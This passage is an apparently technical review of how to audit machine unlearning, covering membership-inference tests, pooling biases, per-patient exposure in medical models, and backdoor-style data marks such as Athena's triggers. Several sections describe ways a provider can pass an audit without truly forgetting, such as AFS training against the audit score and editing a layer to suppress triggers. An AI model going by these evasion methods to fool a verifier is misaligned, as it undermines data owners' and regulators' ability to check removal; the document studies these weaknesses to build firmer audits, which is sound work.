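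*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for reference models and calibration data for image generators. The auditor uses an image generator of a different type from the target model to make an altered version of every suspect image. The target model cannot have trained on these altered images, so they serve as the unseen set. The auditor also passes the suspect images through part of the same generator, to give both sets the same technical artefacts. A statistical method then estimates what share of the suspect images behaves differently from the unseen set.

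Auditing 1,000 images from a generator with 1.5 billion parameters took 42.5 minutes on one A100 processor, while Łapacz and colleagues estimate that training a single reference model would take more than 1,500 hours. The best version of the audit was off by an average of about 6 percentage points on this generator, but on another type of generator every version was off by an average of at least 21 points.

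Łapacz and colleagues left out the case where the model used none of the suspect images, because dataset inference already covers it. This case matters most for a removal audit, because an honest provider's true share is zero. With an estimate of 5% and an error of 6 points, an auditor could not tell whether the provider had removed all of the data or kept 5% of it.

Researchers also disagree about whether an audit should detect when only a small part of a dataset remains. The test in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) mostly worked when models had trained on 75% of a dataset, but at 50% it missed some models on every dataset tried. The paper argues that a model trained on a single record can hardly be said to have used the dataset. That is reasonable in a dispute over copying, but probably not to a patient whose scan is the one record that wasn't removed.

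The smallest retained share of a dataset that an auditor can detect depends on how accurately the test flags single records. Suppose a test flags all retained records but leaves only 2% of unseen records unflagged. A fully removed dataset of 2,000 records will then have about 40 unflagged records, and one with a tenth retained will have about 36. Chance alone moves the count by about 6, so no way of pooling these flags could reliably separate the two cases. With the test that flags 70% of retained records and 30% of unseen ones, the two datasets would have about 600 and 680 flags, and chance would move the count by about 20. Stronger tests on single records would therefore help more than a different way of pooling their results.

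### Letting the audit steer the forgetting

Zhou and colleagues used EMA for more than checking. Their audit to forget software (AFS) makes the audit result part of the training penalty. The provider starts with the original model, the "teacher", and trains a new and usually smaller "student" on part of the remaining data. In each pass through the data:

1. Both models process the training records.
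2. The calibration data set the thresholds for the student, and EMA audits the student on the records to be forgotten.
3. The program adjusts the student to reduce a penalty with three parts.

An earlier version of the paper, *Audit to Forget* (2023), gives the penalty as

$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + L_{\text{distillation}} + L_{\text{audit}}.$$

The first part penalises wrong answers, the second penalises differences from the teacher's outputs, and the third penalises student behaviour that the audit associates with memorisation.

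The next table shows results for 1,000 MNIST digits that Zhou and colleagues wanted a model to forget. Every model except the original was trained on 75% of the original training data, without those digits. The unflagged counts were calculated from the published p-values.

| Model | EMA score on the 1,000 digits | Unflagged digits | Accuracy on new digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 96.2% |
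| Full-size, retrained | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 32 | 95.5% |
| Small, retrained | $5 \times 10^{-12}$ | 46 | 94.6% |
| Small, taught without the audit term | $1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 23 | 95.8% |
| Small, taught with the audit term (AFS) | $5 \times 10^{-23}$ | 91 | 94.7% |

Zhou and colleagues count the lower score as better forgetting. However, retraining without the digits removes them completely, so no model can forget them better than a retrained one. The AFS student left twice as many of the digits unflagged as the small retrained model did. It misclassified at least 9.1% of them, compared with 5.3% of new digits. The audit term had apparently trained it to do unusually badly on the records it was supposed to forget. This unusually high error rate could help someone work out which records the provider deleted.

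The effect also spread to other records. Zhou and colleagues audited 2,000 microscope images of tissue that were still in the student's training data. A small model trained in the ordinary way scored 1 on them, but the AFS student scored 0.000007, so EMA would have wrongly indicated that the provider was no longer using them. Part of the drop came from the teaching method, since a student taught without the audit term scored 0.001. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that AFS can also make a model forget other records with similar features.

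A low EMA score is not independent evidence of removal if the provider trained the model to lower that score. The score is normally informative because a model that never trained on the records tends to make more mistakes on them. AFS can produce those mistakes directly, and three are enough to pass. The student also learns from a teacher that trained on the deleted records, so the teacher's outputs could carry some of the records' influence to the student. An auditor would need a measure that the provider had not optimised, preferably one that compares the student with a retrained model and counts a deviation in either direction as a failure.

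With only 100 digits to forget, EMA wrongly failed the full-size retrained model, which scored 0.157, but passed the AFS student, which scored 0.001. A provider that properly retrained its model would therefore have done worse than one that trained its model to pass the test.

AFS needs only part of the remaining data and gives the provider a smaller, faster model. With half of the training data, the student reached 93.8% accuracy on new digits, compared with 92.8% for a small model retrained on the same half. AFS may therefore be useful as an unlearning method if someone else checks the result in another way. But Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) warn in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* that a provider controls the outputs these checks rely on.

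Zhou and colleagues say that AFS cannot forget one person's record, because the audit has to compare distributions over many records. They suggest that hospitals collect individual requests and process them together once they have enough. A patient who asks for erasure would then have to wait until enough other patients had asked, which is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's requirement to erase data "without undue delay".

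## How far can the membership signal be trusted?

A membership test that applies one confidence threshold to every record tends to mistake easy records for training records.

In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) trained an image classifier on half of CIFAR-10. They then guessed whether each image had been used in training from the classifier's penalty on it, which falls as confidence rises. On an even mix of training and unseen images, the guesses were right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest penalties, where the evidence for membership should be strongest, they were right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest penalties, every guess of "unseen" was correct.

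With a single threshold, very low confidence is good evidence that an ordinary model never trained on a record, but high confidence is only weak evidence that it did. Low confidence is less reliable evidence of removal after unlearning, because a method that merely forces confidence down produces the same low readings.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in the same paper, compares the target model's output on each record only with shadow models' outputs on that same record. The auditor trains these shadow models on known data to imitate the target model.

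1. Draw many random training sets from data like the target's, so that each query record falls into about half of them.
2. Train a shadow model on each set.
3. Run a query record through every shadow model and convert each confidence $p$ into a score, $\phi(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Fit one bell curve to the scores from the models that trained on the record, and another to the scores from the models that did not.
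5. Query the target model, convert its confidence in the same way, and divide the height of the first curve at that score by the height of the second.

Step 3 is necessary because confidences cluster near 0 and 1, so no bell curve fits them. The conversion spreads them out. The auditor then needs to estimate only the average and spread of each curve, which takes far fewer shadow models than estimating its exact shape.

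In symbols, if the curves have averages $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and standard deviations $\sigma_{\text{in}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$, the ratio is

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi(p);\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(\phi(p);\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}.$$

Take an unusual heart scan. Suppose the shadow models that never trained on it give it an average score of 2 (a confidence of 0.88), and those that did give it an average of 4 (0.98), with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The target model's confidence is 0.98, a score of 3.89. The ratio is

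$$\Lambda = \frac{e^{-(3.89-4)^2/2}}{e^{-(3.89-2)^2/2}} = \frac{0.99}{0.17} \approx 5.9,$$

so the target's answer is about six times as probable if it trained on the scan.

For a typical scan, the two averages might be 6.0 and 6.3, which correspond to confidences of 0.9975 and 0.9982. If the target's confidence is 0.998, the ratio is 1.02, which is practically no evidence either way. A single threshold of 0.99 would flag the typical scan but not the unusual one.

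Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models for CIFAR-10 at about six minutes each, which would take one processor roughly 26 hours. The same models can be used for every query record. In a version that needs less computation, the auditor trains only models that never saw the query records and estimates how often such a model would be as confident as the target. For the unusual scan, this is about 3% of the time. With the same number of shadow models, this version detected at most a fifth fewer training records at a strict threshold.

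*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA is widely regarded as the best membership inference attack when false positives must be extremely rare. It also finds that LiRA's success closely tracks the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data. When the two losses are nearly equal, even a strong test has little to detect. A provider can compute this ratio in minutes, but an outside auditor usually can't, because they lack the training data.

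### Why average accuracy hides what matters

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks that both have an average accuracy of 50.05%. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else, so it completely exposes a few people. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user, which makes it useless.

They therefore recommend fixing the false-positive rate (the share of unseen records that a test wrongly flags as training data) at a very low value and reporting the true-positive rate (the share of training records that it flags). The table shows both rates for three tests on CIFAR-10.

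| Test | Average accuracy | Training records flagged when 0.1% of unseen records are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold for all records | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| An earlier test that judges only unusual records | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

LiRA is only about four percentage points more accurate than the single threshold. But if an auditor set each method to flag about one in 1,000 unseen records, LiRA would flag about 84 in 1,000 training records and the single threshold would flag none. A LiRA flag at that setting is strong evidence that the record was in the training data.

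Both error rates matter in a removal audit. A test that detects only 8.4% of training records misses most of them, so if it doesn't flag a patient's scan, that isn't enough reason to tell the patient the scan has been removed.

### Testing a record after unlearning

LiRA compares models that trained on a record with models that did not, but an unlearned model belongs to neither group. Suppose unlearning lowers the target model's confidence on the unusual scan to 0.10, a score of −2.2. Under LiRA, that score is over 30,000 times more probable for a model that never trained on the scan than for one that did. But the score is also more than four standard deviations below what models that never trained on the scan normally give, so it is an obvious sign that someone tampered with the model's answer.

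Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) corrected this with U-LiRA in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. Their auditor trains shadow models on the record, runs the provider's unlearning method on them, and fits the first curve to the results. The second curve still comes from models that never trained on the record. If unlearning works perfectly, the two curves coincide.

They trained 256 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, then ran unlearning on each one 40 separate times, each time with a different random set of 200 images from a single class. Half of the resulting 10,240 models served as shadow models and half as targets. For comparison, they ran the best of the weaker tests used in earlier papers, which applies the same rule to every record.

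Before any unlearning, both tests were right more than 78% of the time. After the two strongest unlearning methods, the weaker test fell below 55%, which looks like near-complete forgetting. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the weaker test were right 54% of the time, U-LiRA would be right 58% to 62% of the time. The weaker test did worse despite an advantage: Hayes and colleagues trained it on the target model's own outputs for records whose status was known.

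This casts doubt on many published claims of successful unlearning, since membership inference is one of the most common ways to evaluate unlearning methods (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2025, *A Reliable Cryptographic Framework for Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*). The rankings in those papers may be more reliable, because both tests put the unlearning methods in a similar order. A test that takes little compute may therefore be good enough to compare two methods, though not to certify one.

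Hayes and colleagues also tried sorting records into three groups: still in use, unlearned and never seen. Records still in use were easy to identify, and most mistakes were between unlearned and never-seen records. A provider that has done nothing is therefore much easier to catch than one whose unlearning method leaves some trace of the data.

Three of their other findings limit what U-LiRA can prove about a single deployed model. First, its verdicts depend heavily on chance. They made 100 models unlearn one image for which the two curves were well separated, varying only the order of the training data. U-LiRA wrongly judged that ten of the models had never seen the image.

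Second, too much unlearning can make the removed data easier to detect. In one study, random strings that a language model had to unlearn were hardest to detect after two passes. Further passes made their probability under the model so low that they became easy to identify again. The study also tested an unlearning method designed to evade U-LiRA by no longer unlearning a string once its probability had fallen far enough. U-LiRA was still right over 75% of the time, because unlearning the remaining strings kept lowering the probability of the finished ones.

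Third, the scores may not follow the bell curves that U-LiRA fits to them. In a constructed example where the unlearned scores formed two humps, U-LiRA was correct about 58% of the time, while a version that estimated the actual shape of the score distribution was correct nearly 80% of the time. Hayes and colleagues point out that a provider could easily give a model two-humped scores without retraining it.

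### RULI and the choice of records

In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) introduced a test called RULI, which estimates the distribution of the scores instead of assuming it is normal. They criticise earlier evaluations for averaging over all records, testing randomly chosen records, and comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one only on accuracy.

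RULI splits U-LiRA's comparison into two tests. The privacy test compares the unlearned model's outputs on the unlearned records with its outputs on records it was never trained on. The efficacy test compares the unlearned model's outputs on the unlearned records with those of a model never trained on them. Naderloui and colleagues separate the tests because unlearning also changes a model's outputs on records it was never trained on, so a retrained model is a poor guide to the unlearned model's outputs on such records.

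They also chose the records differently, first running LiRA to find 600 images that a model strongly memorises and 600 that it hardly memorises. They then unlearned images from both groups together and measured privacy on the memorised ones. The next table shows the effects of the test and the records separately, on CIFAR-10. SCRUB moves a model's answers on the unwanted records away from its original answers while keeping its answers on other records steady. The sparsity method sets many parameters to zero and then trains further on the remaining data. The U-LiRA figures come from Naderloui and colleagues' re-implementation.

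| Records and test | SCRUB, accuracy | SCRUB, detected at 1% false positives | Sparsity, accuracy | Sparsity, detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images of one class, U-LiRA | 53.8% | 1.1% | 50.2% | 0.5% |
| Random images of one class, RULI | 53.3% | 1.7% | 51.7% | 1.4% |
| Strongly memorised images, U-LiRA | 62.8% | 8.6% | 55.7% | 1.6% |
| Strongly memorised images, RULI | 65.5% | 11.8% | 54.4% | 1.4% |

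Most of the improvement in detection comes from the choice of records. Switching to strongly memorised images raised U-LiRA's detection rate on SCRUB from 1.1% to 8.6%, while switching from U-LiRA to RULI on the same images added about three percentage points. U-LiRA did slightly better than RULI on the sparsity method.

The efficacy test reversed the ranking of the two unlearning methods. The sparsity method leaked almost nothing in the privacy test, but its models could be distinguished from retrained ones 81% of the time, compared with 67% for SCRUB. Setting parameters to zero probably changes a model's answers on many records at once, which reveals that someone altered the model but not which records they removed. A hospital worried about exposure would therefore prefer the sparsity method, unless it wanted a model equivalent to a retrained one. Only a provider can run the efficacy test,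 because it requires answers from models trained without the records.

Unlearning can also reduce privacy for people whose data are retained. Hayes and colleagues found that one method made nearly 70% of the retained images in the tested class easier to identify as training data. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) used its own likelihood-ratio test and found that most approximate methods did not protect either the deleted or the retained records satisfactorily. An audit limited to the departing hospital's scans would miss any harm to patients of the other hospitals.

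### How pooling magnifies a small bias

Pooling makes a weak test look powerful. Suppose a test flags 55% of training records and 50% of others. If the provider kept all of a 2,000-record query dataset, the auditor expects 1,100 flags, and if it removed them all, 1,000. When each record has an even chance of a flag, the standard deviation of the total is

$$\sqrt{2000 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 22.$$

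The extra 100 flags are about 4.5 standard deviations, which chance would produce only about four times in a million.

That calculation assumes that the test would flag exactly 50% of the query records if the model had never trained on them. An auditor cannot observe this rate on the target model and has to estimate it from a control set of other data that the model certainly never saw. Suppose the query scans are slightly clearer than the control scans, and the test flags 55% of them even though the model never trained on them. The auditor again counts 1,100 flags instead of the 1,000 expected from the control set, and wrongly accuses a provider that removed all the records.

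The same five-point bias can also lead the auditor to wrongly clear a model. If the control scans are the clearer ones, the test may flag 55% of them and 55% of a fully retained query dataset, so the auditor finds no difference. Testing more records only makes the wrong verdict look more certain. With 20,000 records, a five-point bias adds 1,000 flags, while the standard deviation is 71.

Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, found a much larger bias. Their score was the probability that a test ranks a random deleted record as more likely to be training data than a random control record. Auditors commonly read a score near 0.5 as a sign of forgetting. Gulati and Wunder tested this on models retrained without the deleted records, using two collections of text. The retrained model scored close to the expected 0.5 on one collection but 0.122 on the other, because the control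 texts there looked far more like training data than the deleted ones did. An unlearned model that scored 0.5 on the second collection would appear to have forgotten perfectly while behaving very differently from a retrained one.

Medical images from different hospitals create the same difficulty. In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) attacked two public chest X-ray classifiers, one trained on images from a Stanford hospital and the other on images from a Boston hospital. For each classifier, the other hospital's images served as the unseen group. The same kind of score was 0.61 for one classifier and 0.65 for the other. If one hospital's images were simply easier to classify, one score should have been above 0.5 and the other below. But a classifier trained on entirely different Stanford images would probably also do better on Stanford's images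 than on Boston's, so the scores do not establish that either model memorised particular images. Knolle and colleagues warn that the results are not comparable with tests where both groups come from one source, although they consider the mismatch realistic for an attacker.

An auditor can measure the bias by running the test on models trained on neither the query nor the control records. If those models flag 54% of the query records and 50% of the control records, four of the five points are not due to membership. LiRA makes this correction for each record by comparing the target model with shadow models on that same record. But it assumes that the shadow models were trained the same way as the target. If they weren't, all the curves shift together and the bias returns.

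A strict threshold also helps when pooling results across records. At the rates in the CIFAR-10 table, LiRA would flag about two of 2,000 records if all had been removed and 168 if all had been retained. If the provider had kept a tenth of them, LiRA would flag about 19, which is still easy to distinguish from two. The test that flags 55% of retained records and 50% of removed ones would produce only ten extra flags if a tenth were kept, well within chance variation. However, these rates come from a model that had not undergone unlearning, with shadow models trained on closely matched data. If poor matching raised the actual false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, a fully removed dataset would produce 20 flags and look as if a tenth of it remained.

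### When an attack fails

Even with good control data, a membership test can find nothing simply because it is weak, though the provider will present the result as proof of forgetting. *SMI* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary membership tests also have a more basic problem. They learn to separate training records from unseen ones, but an unlearned record may resemble neither. If the test does not recognise such a record as training data, it labels the record "unseen" by default.

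They support this with a theorem that puts an upper limit on the test's error. The limit includes a term that grows as the audited records diverge from the records on which the auditor developed the test. An upper limit allows for large errors but doesn't prove that they occur, so the claim that such audits are systematically too optimistic needs support from experiments like those of Hayes and colleagues. U-LiRA and RULI avoid the worst of the mismatch by training on unlearned examples, but they need dozens or hundreds of shadow models.

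Statistical Membership Inference (SMI) trains no models at all. It takes the features that the target model computes for three groups of records (known training records, known unseen records and the records under audit) and looks for the mixture of the first two groups that best matches the third:

$$F_{\text{audited}} \approx (1-\rho)\,F_{\text{training}} + \rho\,F_{\text{unseen}}.$$

This $\rho$ is unrelated to the ratio in Liu and Tsaftaris's method. It estimates how far forgetting has progressed, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. With a single feature that averages 4 on training records, 2 on unseen records and 2.5 on the audited ones, matching the averages gives

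$$\rho = \frac{4 - 2.5}{4 - 2} = 0.75.$$

The actual method matches the way many features vary together, and a variant compares the groups with a kernel, as the MMD does. The auditor repeats the calculation on random resamples of the audited records and reports the range containing the middle 90% of results, which indicates how stable the estimate is.

Sun and colleagues report that SMI outperformed all the membership attacks they compared it with. But the mixture formula is hard to reconcile with their own argument. If unlearned records resemble neither group, no mixture of the two will describe them well. In the one-feature example, if unlearning overshoots and the audited records average 1, the formula gives 1.5. Since $\rho$ cannot exceed 1, the auditor would record complete forgetting even though the records look nothing like unseen ones. An auditor should therefore also check how closely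 the best mixture fits the audited records.

SMI also needs access that a departing hospital rarely has. The features normally come from inside the model, and the known training records would have to come from the other hospitals. The unseen records are a control set, so they are also subject to the bias described above, which resampling the audited records does not reveal.

Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) base the audit in *Auditing Machine Unlearning* on a "proof of ignorance", which is meant to establish that the model lacks knowledge of the data. This would be stronger evidence than a failed attempt to extract that knowledge. The audit requires no retrained model for comparison, no large set of shadow models and no changes to the original training. In tests of ten unlearning methods on six datasets, retraining and further training could both produce effective forgetting. Methods that deliberately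 worsen the model's performance on the data did not, and they also damaged the model. Methods based on the curvature of the penalty failed too, even those with a formal certificate.

The result for further training conflicts with the guessing game of Sarmasarkar and colleagues, in which further training on the remaining data was among the worst methods for randomly chosen images. Curvature-based methods did poorly in both audits. Different standards may explain part of the disagreement, because any detectable difference counts against a method in the guessing game, while a model could count as ignorant of a record and still retain a faint statistical trace of it. Ye and colleagues add that forgetting can be effective even when the target data remain in the original dataset. If the model trained on those data again, the audit would have cleared a model whose target data had not been removed,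 which is a false clearance by Liu and Tsaftaris's definition.

Closeness to a retrained model is not conclusive evidence of removal either. *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy-Based Unlearning* (2026) counts a record as forgotten if the unlearned model's answer is closer to a retrained model's than to the original model's. Training the model to increase its error on the deleted records scored well on this measure but made the model unusable.

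### Patients for whom the attack almost always works

Averages also conceal differences between people. In their main experiment, Knolle and colleagues measured how exposed each patient was in seven medical datasets, which included X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. They then calculated, for every record, the probability that a model that had trained on it would be more confident than one that had not. With the averages and standard deviations from LiRA, this is

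$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The unusual heart scan above would score 0.92 and the typical one 0.58. A patient's score is the highest among their records, because identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the training data.

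The attack's overall success on each dataset was close to guessing, but every dataset contained a small group of patients for whom the attack was nearly perfect. Reporting overall success at a very low false-positive rate, as Carlini and colleagues recommend, did not reveal these patients either. Taking the highest of several scores exaggerates the risk slightly, because some records score high by luck. But with 200 models, the standard error for a record whose true score is 0.5 is about 0.04, so luck cannot explain scores of 0.95 or more.

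The size of the exposed group depends heavily on the model. On the skin photographs, no patient reached 0.95 with the smallest network. The share of patients who did rose to one in 10,000 and then one in 1,000 with larger networks, and to one in ten with the largest. The larger networks also made better diagnoses, so a provider has a good reason to choose them.

Exposure was also higher in groups that were rare in the data. Knolle and colleagues examined the most exposed 1% of records in each dataset. In the emergency-department data, patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common in that 1% than in the whole dataset, and Black patients were 31% more common. In the mammogram data, images with findings suspicious of cancer were almost 13 times as common in the most exposed 1% as in the whole dataset, although the models were trained only to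 assess breast density.

These models had not undergone unlearning, but Hayes and colleagues found similar unevenness in models that had. Every unlearning method they tested made some of the deleted images easier to detect than before. An audit that reports one score for the departing hospital could therefore be correct about the dataset as a whole but wrong about the patients with the most at stake. Suppose 20 of the hospital's 2,000 scans are strongly memorised and the test is no better than a coin toss on the rest. If the provider keeps all 2,000, the test will flag all 20 memorised scans, instead of the ten expected by chance. The ten extra flags will be hard to distinguish from chance, because the total number of flags has a standard deviation of about 22.

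Breaking results down by person can reveal retained data that an overall score misses. *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) tested a system that recognises people across photographs, simulating a provider that had agreed to forget 676 people but secretly kept some of them. When it kept 14, about 2%, the overall score showed nothing unusual because the 662 people it had really removed diluted the signal. Ranking people by their average result put all 14 in the top 15, and an auditor who checked the 14 highest-ranked people would have found 13 of them.

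Knolle and colleagues want privacy audits to report results for each person, or for each record if nobody knows which records belong to the same person. A removal audit could use the shadow models to calculate in advance a score for how well the test can work for each patient. If the score is near 0.5, the audit should report "cannot tell", because the target model's confidence would look the same with or without the patient's data. Only patients with high scores can get a meaningful "removed" or "not removed" result.

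Individual results need a stricter threshold than a pooled result. If the test wrongly flags 0.1% of unseen records and each patient has 20 scans, about 2% of patients whose data were fully removed will have at least one flagged scan, assuming the errors are independent. Among 2,000 such patients, that is about 40 false alarms.

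## Do marks placed in the data, or access to the earlier model, make the audit firmer?

In the audits so far, the auditor has to estimate how the target model would behave if it had never trained on the query records. A data owner who plans ahead can avoid much of this estimation. The owner can mark some records before handing over the data, so that a model trained on them responds in a recognisable way. The owner can also save the model's answers before asking for removal and later compare them with the new model's.

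### Secret triggers

*Athena* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2022) adapts the backdoor attack, in which someone plants a trigger in the training data that later makes the model give a chosen answer. For small images, its trigger is four pixels set to a fixed value.

1. The user picks the positions of the four pixels and a target label at random, and keeps both secret.
2. The user adds the trigger to some of their images, changes the labels of those images to the target label, and hands over all their data.
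3. Once the model is running, the user sends it new images with the trigger and counts how often it returns the target label.
4. After the provider reports the removal, the user repeats the count.

A model trained on the marked images returns the target label nearly every time, while any other model should return it about as often as chance, or 10% of the time with ten classes. The user trains no comparison models and needs only the labels, so the test works even on services that don't provide probabilities.

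The default assumption is that the provider removed the data, the opposite of the default in EMA. Let $q$ be the response rate of a model without the user's data and $p$ the rate of a model with them. The user can measure $p$ before asking for removal, and estimate $q$ with a fresh trigger that the model has never seen. If the user sends $n$ images and raises the alarm when at least $c$ of them get the target label, the two error rates are

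$$\text{false alarm} = \sum_{k=c}^{n} \binom{n}{k} q^k (1-q)^{n-k}, \qquad \text{false clearance} = \sum_{k=0}^{c-1} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

With $n = 5$, $q = 0.1$ and $p = 0.8$, raising an alarm at three or more responses gives a false-alarm rate of 0.9% and a false-clearance rate of 5.8%. Requiring four responses lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.05% but raises the false-clearance rate to 26%.

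More queries reduce both false alarms and missed detections. Sommer and colleagues used 30 queries, with a false-alarm rate of at most 0.1%. At the rates they measured on CIFAR-10, the alarm threshold is nine responses with the mark's target label. A model that still contains the data would give about 29 such responses, and one without the data about two.

The table shows the results when 5% of users planted triggers, each in half of their own records. The first false-clearance column uses the formula with the average response rates. The second accounts for differences between individual users.

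| Dataset | Response, data kept | Response, data removed | False clearance, by formula | False clearance, single user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwriting) | 95.6% | 11.0% | $3 \times 10^{-22}$ | 2.1% |
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 99.98% | 8.5% | $2 \times 10^{-77}$ | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | 7.8% | $4 \times 10^{-24}$ | 3.8% |
| ImageNet | 93.9% | 0.1% | $2 \times 10^{-34}$ | 0.04% |
| AG News (text) | 95.6% | 26.5% | $7 \times 10^{-12}$ | 8.1% |
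| 20News (text) | 75.4% | 4.5% | $3 \times 10^{-10}$ | 7.0% |

The single-user column is the one to rely on. The formula treats the 30 answers as independent and gives every user the average response rate, but a trigger can work well for most users and badly for a few. If the trigger failed completely for one user in 25, that alone would put the false-clearance rate near 4%, however many queries those users sent. Marking is still a large improvement. With the same 30 queries and limit on false alarms, a membership test on unmarked records had a false-clearance rate between 72% and almost 100%.

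False alarms also vary between users. Some users whose data was never in the training set still got high response rates, probably because another user had chosen a similar trigger and the same target label. Sommer and colleagues suggest that users pool their results or plant several triggers each. When three users pooled their results, the false-clearance rate fell below 0.001% on all four image datasets.

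The provider must not know who is querying the model, or it could answer that user from a model trained without their data. It could also try to remove the triggers. On CIFAR-10, three published defences lowered the response rate to between 59% and 76%, but the false-clearance rate calculated from the formula was still below 0.1%. In a simulation where the provider found and removed 70% of the marked images, the response rate fell to 25% and the false-clearance rate rose to 80%.

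None of those defences relies on knowing in advance which images carry a trigger, but a provider who receives a removal request knows which records to look at. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that the provider could then suppress the response to the triggers with little work. They planted triggers in 1% of CIFAR-10's training images and assumed that the provider knew only a tenth of the marked images. Editing a single layer of the network cut the response rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, low enough to pass Athena's test. When the edited layer was the last one, a single training step on 120 clean and 8 marked images restored the response rate to between 76% and 100%. A model trained without triggers stayed at 1% to 2% after the same step, so the edited network had retained what it learned from the marked images.

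### A coin toss for each record

*A General Framework for Data-Use Auditing of ML Models* (Huang, Gong and Reiter, 2024) describes a mark that leaves the labels unchanged and limits the chance of a false accusation. The owner makes two versions of each image by adding a faint pattern to one copy and subtracting it from the other. No pixel changes by more than 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. The owner publishes one version, chosen by coin toss, and keeps the other secret. Later, the owner runs a membership test on both versions to see which looks more like training data.

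If the model never trained on the published versions, each has a 50% chance of winning its pair, regardless of the model's biases. Suppose the model is more confident on sharper images, and one version in each pair is slightly sharper. The published version was chosen by coin flip, so it is the sharper one in about half of the pairs, and the bias cancels out. An ordinary control set doesn't protect against such biases, because its records weren't assigned at random. Here every record also has its own control, with the same patient, scanner and diagnosis.

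The coin also solves a problem with the heart scans, where many images come from the same patient and the model's errors cluster. The tosses remain independent even if the images are not. For a model that never trained on the data, the number of wins $W$ among $N$ pairs therefore follows

$$W \sim \text{Binomial}\left(N, \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

With 1,000 pairs, the owner can claim that the model used the data if the membership test picks the published version in at least 527 pairs, which would happen by chance less than 5% of the time. If the model trained on all 1,000 published images and the test picks correctly in 55% of pairs, the owner would detect the use about 93% of the time. If the provider had kept only a tenth of the images, the chance of detection would be about 9%.

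Huang, Gong and Reiter check the pairs one at a time and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, which saves queries. Repeatedly checking the result of an ordinary test would raise the false-alarm rate, because each check is another chance for a false alarm. Their method uses confidence intervals that hold simultaneously at every stopping point, so the overall false-alarm rate stays below 5%.

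Huang, Gong and Reiter tested the method on three collections of photographs. The owner's images made up 10% of the training data, and the marks lowered the models' accuracy by less than one percentage point. The method detected the use of the owner's images in all 20 runs on each collection, even when the model returned only labels and the owner did not know the correct ones. On CIFAR-10, detection took about 1,100 pairs when the model returned full probabilities and about 2,300 with the least information. Each pair needs 32 queries, because the membership test averages over 16 altered copies of each of its two versions. The researchers estimate that an audit costs between a few dollars and a hundred dollars.

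For text, the two versions are paraphrases. After one pass of training Meta's language model Llama 2 on 10,000 sentences, including 1,000 marked ones, the test detected the use of the marked data in all 20 runs on each of three datasets.

The method made no false detections in 20 runs on models that had not used the marked images. Twenty runs are too few to establish that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, since a method with a 10% rate would also make no errors in 20 runs about 12% of the time. The 5% limit is instead supported by the proof, which depends only on the coin being fair and the model having had no access to the published versions.

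That proof covers only false alarms. A provider that keeps the data can pass because the membership test is weak, and an owner with few records is especially likely to fail to detect its use. When the owner's images were 1% of CIFAR-10's training data and the model returned only labels, the method detected the use in 8 of 20 runs. Huang, Gong and Reiter propose the method for verifying unlearning but report no experiment on an unlearned model.

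An owner could strengthen such an audit by running the test before asking for removal. If it easily detects the data in the old model but not in the new one, a weak test is a less likely explanation for the second result. The owner should probably also check for deviations in both directions. Because a coin flip decided which version in each pair was published, a retrained model would favour each version half of the time, and the owner knows this without retraining one. If the hidden versions win clearly more than half of the pairs, the unlearning method has probably pushed confidence in the published ones too low.

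A regulator would need evidence that the owner did not choose the hidden versions afterwards to get the desired result. Huang, Gong and Reiter suggest that the owner deposit a cryptographic commitment to both versions with a third party before publishing. The commitment is a short code that reveals nothing about the images but would no longer match if the owner changed them.

### Marks for owners with few records

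Chen and Pattabiraman (2025), in *Anonymity Unveiled*, tried to make marking work for ordinary people who contribute only a few images. Their tool, MembershipTracker, needs marks on 0.005% to 0.1% of the training set. For the consortium's 25,344 heart scans, 0.1% would be about 25 images.

MembershipTracker blends an unusual feature and computer-generated noise into each image so that the model memorises the image as an outlier. The user does not change any labels or train any models. The user audits the model by combining the evidence from all the marked images and comparing it with results on images that the model did not train on.

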